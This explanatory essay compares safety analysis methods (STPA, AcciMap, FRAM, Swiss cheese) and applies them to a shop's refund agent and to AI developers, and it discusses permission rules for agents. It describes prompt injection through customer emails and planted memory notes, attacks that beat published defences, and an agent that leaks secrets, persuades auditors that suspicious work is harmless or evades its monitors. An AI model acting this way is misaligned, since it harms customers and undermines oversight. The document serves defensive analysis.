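The right-hand column shows two weaknesses. The agent learns that a payment went through but not whether the customer deserved it, a flaw similar to that of the warning light at Three Mile Island. The supervisor also learns about refunds only from the agent she is supposed to supervise.

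In the third stage, the staff ask how each order could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider. The order might not come when it should, come when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. These are some answers for two of the orders:

| Order | Missing | Wrongly given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund | An honest customer gets nothing | A fraudster gets money | The agent pays before the goods come back | Not applicable |
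| Supervisor freezes refunds | A theft continues all night | A false alarm makes honest customers wait | The freeze comes after the money has gone | The freeze ends before anyone has fixed the weakness |

A freeze that ends too early is easy to overlook, and OpenAI made this mistake when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026.

Finally, the staff look for reasons why each unsafe order might happen. The supervisor could freeze refunds too late because she sees them only in the evening. She might need permission from Finance, which doesn't want to upset customers in December. Or she might believe the agent's explanation, which is based on a fraudster's email. The agent has a process model too, partly stored in its memory, where a customer could plant a false note. The security manager's original sketch left the memory out, but anyone who asks where the agent gets its information about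 a customer will soon find it.

Most of the resulting defences don't involve the model. The shop could alert the supervisor when hourly refunds pass a limit, let her freeze refunds without asking anyone, and show her the order record as well as the agent's account. A Swiss cheese diagram would have shown the supervisor as a single slice, and the staff might never have discussed her authority to act.

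### One derailment, three methods

One way to test whether the choice of method matters is to apply several methods to the same accident. Underwood and Waterson (2013) did this in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, using the derailment of an express train near Grayrigg in north-west England on 23 February 2007. The train came off the rails at a set of points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. One passenger died, and 30 passengers and crew were seriously hurt.

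The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. An inspection five days earlier should have revealed the damage. A local manager had volunteered to combine it with his own inspection because staff were short and access to the track was limited, but he forgot to check the points. The records wrongly showed that he had checked them.

Underwood and Waterson used the official accident report as their only source for all three analyses. One analysis used AcciMap. Another used STAMP, which is the theory behind STPA and has its own procedure for investigating accidents. The third used a version of the Swiss cheese model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted for its investigators.

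| Method | What it emphasised | What it showed poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| ATSB model | Few mistakes by individuals, but many difficult working conditions and weak controls, often due to the rail company's approach to maintenance | Information that managers should have received but didn't |
| AcciMap | Management decisions and their effects lower down, such as a track access policy that left less time for inspections | The same missing information, and the role of government, which the accident report didn't cover |
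| STAMP | Who was responsible for safety on each level, what they knew and why they acted as they did | The whole accident in one drawing |

With all three methods, the analysis went well beyond the manager who forgot. Underwood and Waterson conclude that the Swiss cheese model is still a reasonable basis for investigating accidents if investigators apply it through a detailed method such as the ATSB's, which is a more favourable conclusion than the model's critics would expect. However, the ATSB had borrowed the format of its chart from the AcciMap, and Underwood and Waterson added a level for the regulator, so their version showed much more than a row of slices with holes.

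The study can't show whether the methods would have led investigators to put defences in different places, because Underwood and Waterson left out the last stage of STAMP's procedure, which produces recommendations. An investigator who noticed the missing feedback might have recommended an automatic warning about overdue inspections, and one who concentrated on working conditions might have asked for more access to the track, but either might have recommended both.

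The comparison also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it, because Underwood carried out the ATSB and STAMP analyses and Waterson made the AcciMap. They then checked each other's work and discussed any differences until they agreed. They acknowledge that each applying all three methods independently would have been better, but they didn't have the resources. They judged the AcciMap less reliable than the others because it comes with less guidance, but they didn't test this.

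Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same documents to disagree, because they could reasonably choose different losses, boundaries and controllers, and so find different hazards. In their view, a method such as STPA makes these choices visible so that others can challenge them, but doesn't remove them. One person at the shop might include the bank as a controller because it can block a payment, while another might treat it as outside the system and never consider asking for its help.

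In *Visualising safety*, de Vries and Bligård (2019) used five models to describe the work of maritime pilots and of the operators who monitor ship traffic from the shore. The models highlighted different aspects of the work, but how useful a model was for assessing safety in advance depended on how people applied it, not on its methodology. If this is also true outside shipping, the shop may gain more from inviting the supervisor to the meeting than from replacing its pipeline diagram with an STPA.

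### STPA at AI companies

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of STPA. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers also showed them Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and multiply scores for each failure's severity, likelihood and detection.

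The participants liked the structure of both methods, since their own work often had little. Several liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed, and one praised the "quadrant logic" of its four questions. They found it harder to decide where a system ends, particularly for a language model with thousands of possible uses. One researcher said it was difficult even to get colleagues to write down a model of the entire system. One reason, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), is that data teams, executives, product managers and regulators all influence the design of an AI system.

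Others doubted that their employers would adopt either method. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Participants wanted evidence that STPA works before they tried it. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, which left too little time to discuss the final stage properly. They are better evidence of whether people would use STPA than of what it would find.

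Mylius tried the method on a scenario from an existing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research and wants to stop it from leaking company secrets. His analysis identified several causes that the safety case had not spelled out:

- The security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the team lacks the authority to overrule its managers.
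- The agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- A command to clear the agent's memory doesn't work, and nothing in the system checks whether it did.

The delayed shutdown combined a technical event with an organisational weakness, and STPA should be good at finding dangers of this kind. An STPA of OpenAI's hacking tests before the alarm in June 2026 would at least have made someone ask who could stop a run and what might discourage them from doing so.

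Mylius cautions that the published safety case was a sketch that was not meant to be complete, and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, and let only one use STPA.

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to a similar case, an imaginary AI developer that uses agents to write its own code, which they based on real companies' public documents. First, they looked for gaps in those documents using a method related to STPA and designed for early designs. The documents gave someone the power to expand the use of a model, but named nobody with the power to restrict it. The documents also mentioned an authority to pause a model without saying who holds it. The companies may well have people with these powers, but outsiders can't check.

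STPA then drew attention to delay. A command to shut down an agent may come after the harm because a warning sat in a queue or the company's procedure took too long.

Analysts use the remaining method, Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. One team in the scenario sets the rules for developers, agents, code reviewers and monitors. If that team is under pressure to save time, it may loosen all four sets of rules a little, and each change will look reasonable by itself. This is a common-cause failure that develops over months.

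FRAM also revealed that human reviewers tend to confirm what the agent says it did, because they read its explanation together with its code. The shop's supervisor is in the same position.

The three methods were complementary, but the same researchers applied all of them and relied partly on language models to suggest possible problems. FRAM is meant for studying people at work, but the researchers studied only documents. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as candidates for a company to check.

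### Time, skill and oversized drawings

STAMP took Underwood and Waterson about twice as long as either of the other methods. It also produced several documents instead of one picture, which would make the accident harder to explain to non-specialists. They suggest STAMP may suit researchers better than investigators, who face pressure to finish quickly. In his doctoral thesis, Underwood looked at the gap between the methods researchers favour and those practitioners use. He recommended adapting the methods to practitioners' needs, but did not expect the gap to close completely.

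Mylius thinks people exaggerate how much effort STPA takes. He estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. In a trial at Google, two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months and found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but a co-author of the STPA handbook helped write the account of the trial, and it is easier to recognise an important defect after the incident.

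The analysis grows quickly. Mylius's example has at least 24 orders that one part of the system can give another. Asking four questions about each means at least 96 questions before anyone looks for a cause. Carlucci and colleagues kept their drawing to three controllers and a codebase because a full version would have been too dense for their purpose. They had to merge monitoring, access control and much else into larger boxes, so their diagram can hide parts of the system just as a pipeline diagram can.

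Language models can do some of the analysis, though they may influence which dangers people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines this risk by running an STPA on an AI tool that helps people carry out STPAs. This produced 21 principles for the tool's analyses and 8 for the people and software around it.

People can't decide what to pay for from a longer list of dangers alone. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because they couldn't tell from public documents how often each problem occurs. The shop would have the same difficulty with its own results. To choose among 50 unsafe orders, it would probably score them, which would bring back the problems with risk matrices.

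### Two short rules about permissions

A small business may prefer a five-minute test of what an agent is allowed to do, such as the one in Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write to it and tell it to send the data out.

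The refund agent has all three, since it can open the order database, read strangers' emails and reply to them. A typical response would be to buy a better filter. Willison is deeply suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once:

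1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Real attackers also learn from their failures. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. In the originally reported results, almost no attacks got through most of these defences. Attackers who could keep adjusting their methods beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a contest with a $20,000 prize beat all 12.

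Willison's trifecta is about stolen data, and a fraudster who wants a refund may have no interest in data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this danger by widening the last item. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
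- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The shop can therefore consider removing each property in turn. If it replaced emails with a form made of tick boxes, strangers could no longer write to the agent, but the agent couldn't read a complaint. Without the order database, it couldn't check a claim. The most practical choice is to let the agent draft refunds and replies for a clerk to approve, an option that is easy to miss when defences are drawn as a row of slices.

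Meta's rule also has gaps. Its original diagram marked an agent with any two of the properties as "safe". Willison, posting online as simonw, objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things could do harm even without private data. For example, a hostile email could cause it to cancel deliveries. He also noticed that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity, which is much of its appeal. Meta later revised the diagram.

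The rule also applies only within a single session. If the refund agent saves a customer's false note in its memory, a later session could start with hostile text that nobody counts as untrustworthy. The clerk's approval helps only if the clerk pays attention, and Meta warns that people may confirm an action blindly. It recommends using the rule alongside layered defence and least privilege.

Most importantly, both rules are about attackers. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a hostile message from an outsider to do so.

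*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no attacker. A user's calendar gains a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. An agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, and the email reveals what the appointment is for. The agent can leak a secret in this way even if every calendar entry comes from someone trustworthy and the agent therefore satisfies both short rules.

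Doshi and colleagues would use STPA to find dangers like this and then turn the results into rules that software outside the agent enforces. Each rule forbids an action, requires it, lets it go ahead automatically, or makes it wait for a person's confirmation. The shop might forbid refunds above the price of the order, require a reply to every claim, allow small refunds for returned goods, and ask a clerk about the rest. Unlike either permission rule, the compulsory reply would help the honest customer whom the agent would otherwise ignore. Fewer requests for confirmation should also help, because people who see too many stop reading them.

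The researchers tested the idea in a mathematical model of the calendar agent. Without the rules, a software search of the model quickly found ways for private data to leak. With the rules, it found no leaks among the sequences of actions it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. But the researchers had not yet built the software that would check a real agent's actions. The rules also depend on accurate labels. If the shop's database doesn't mark a customer's address as private, a rule against sending private data won't stop the agent from sending it.
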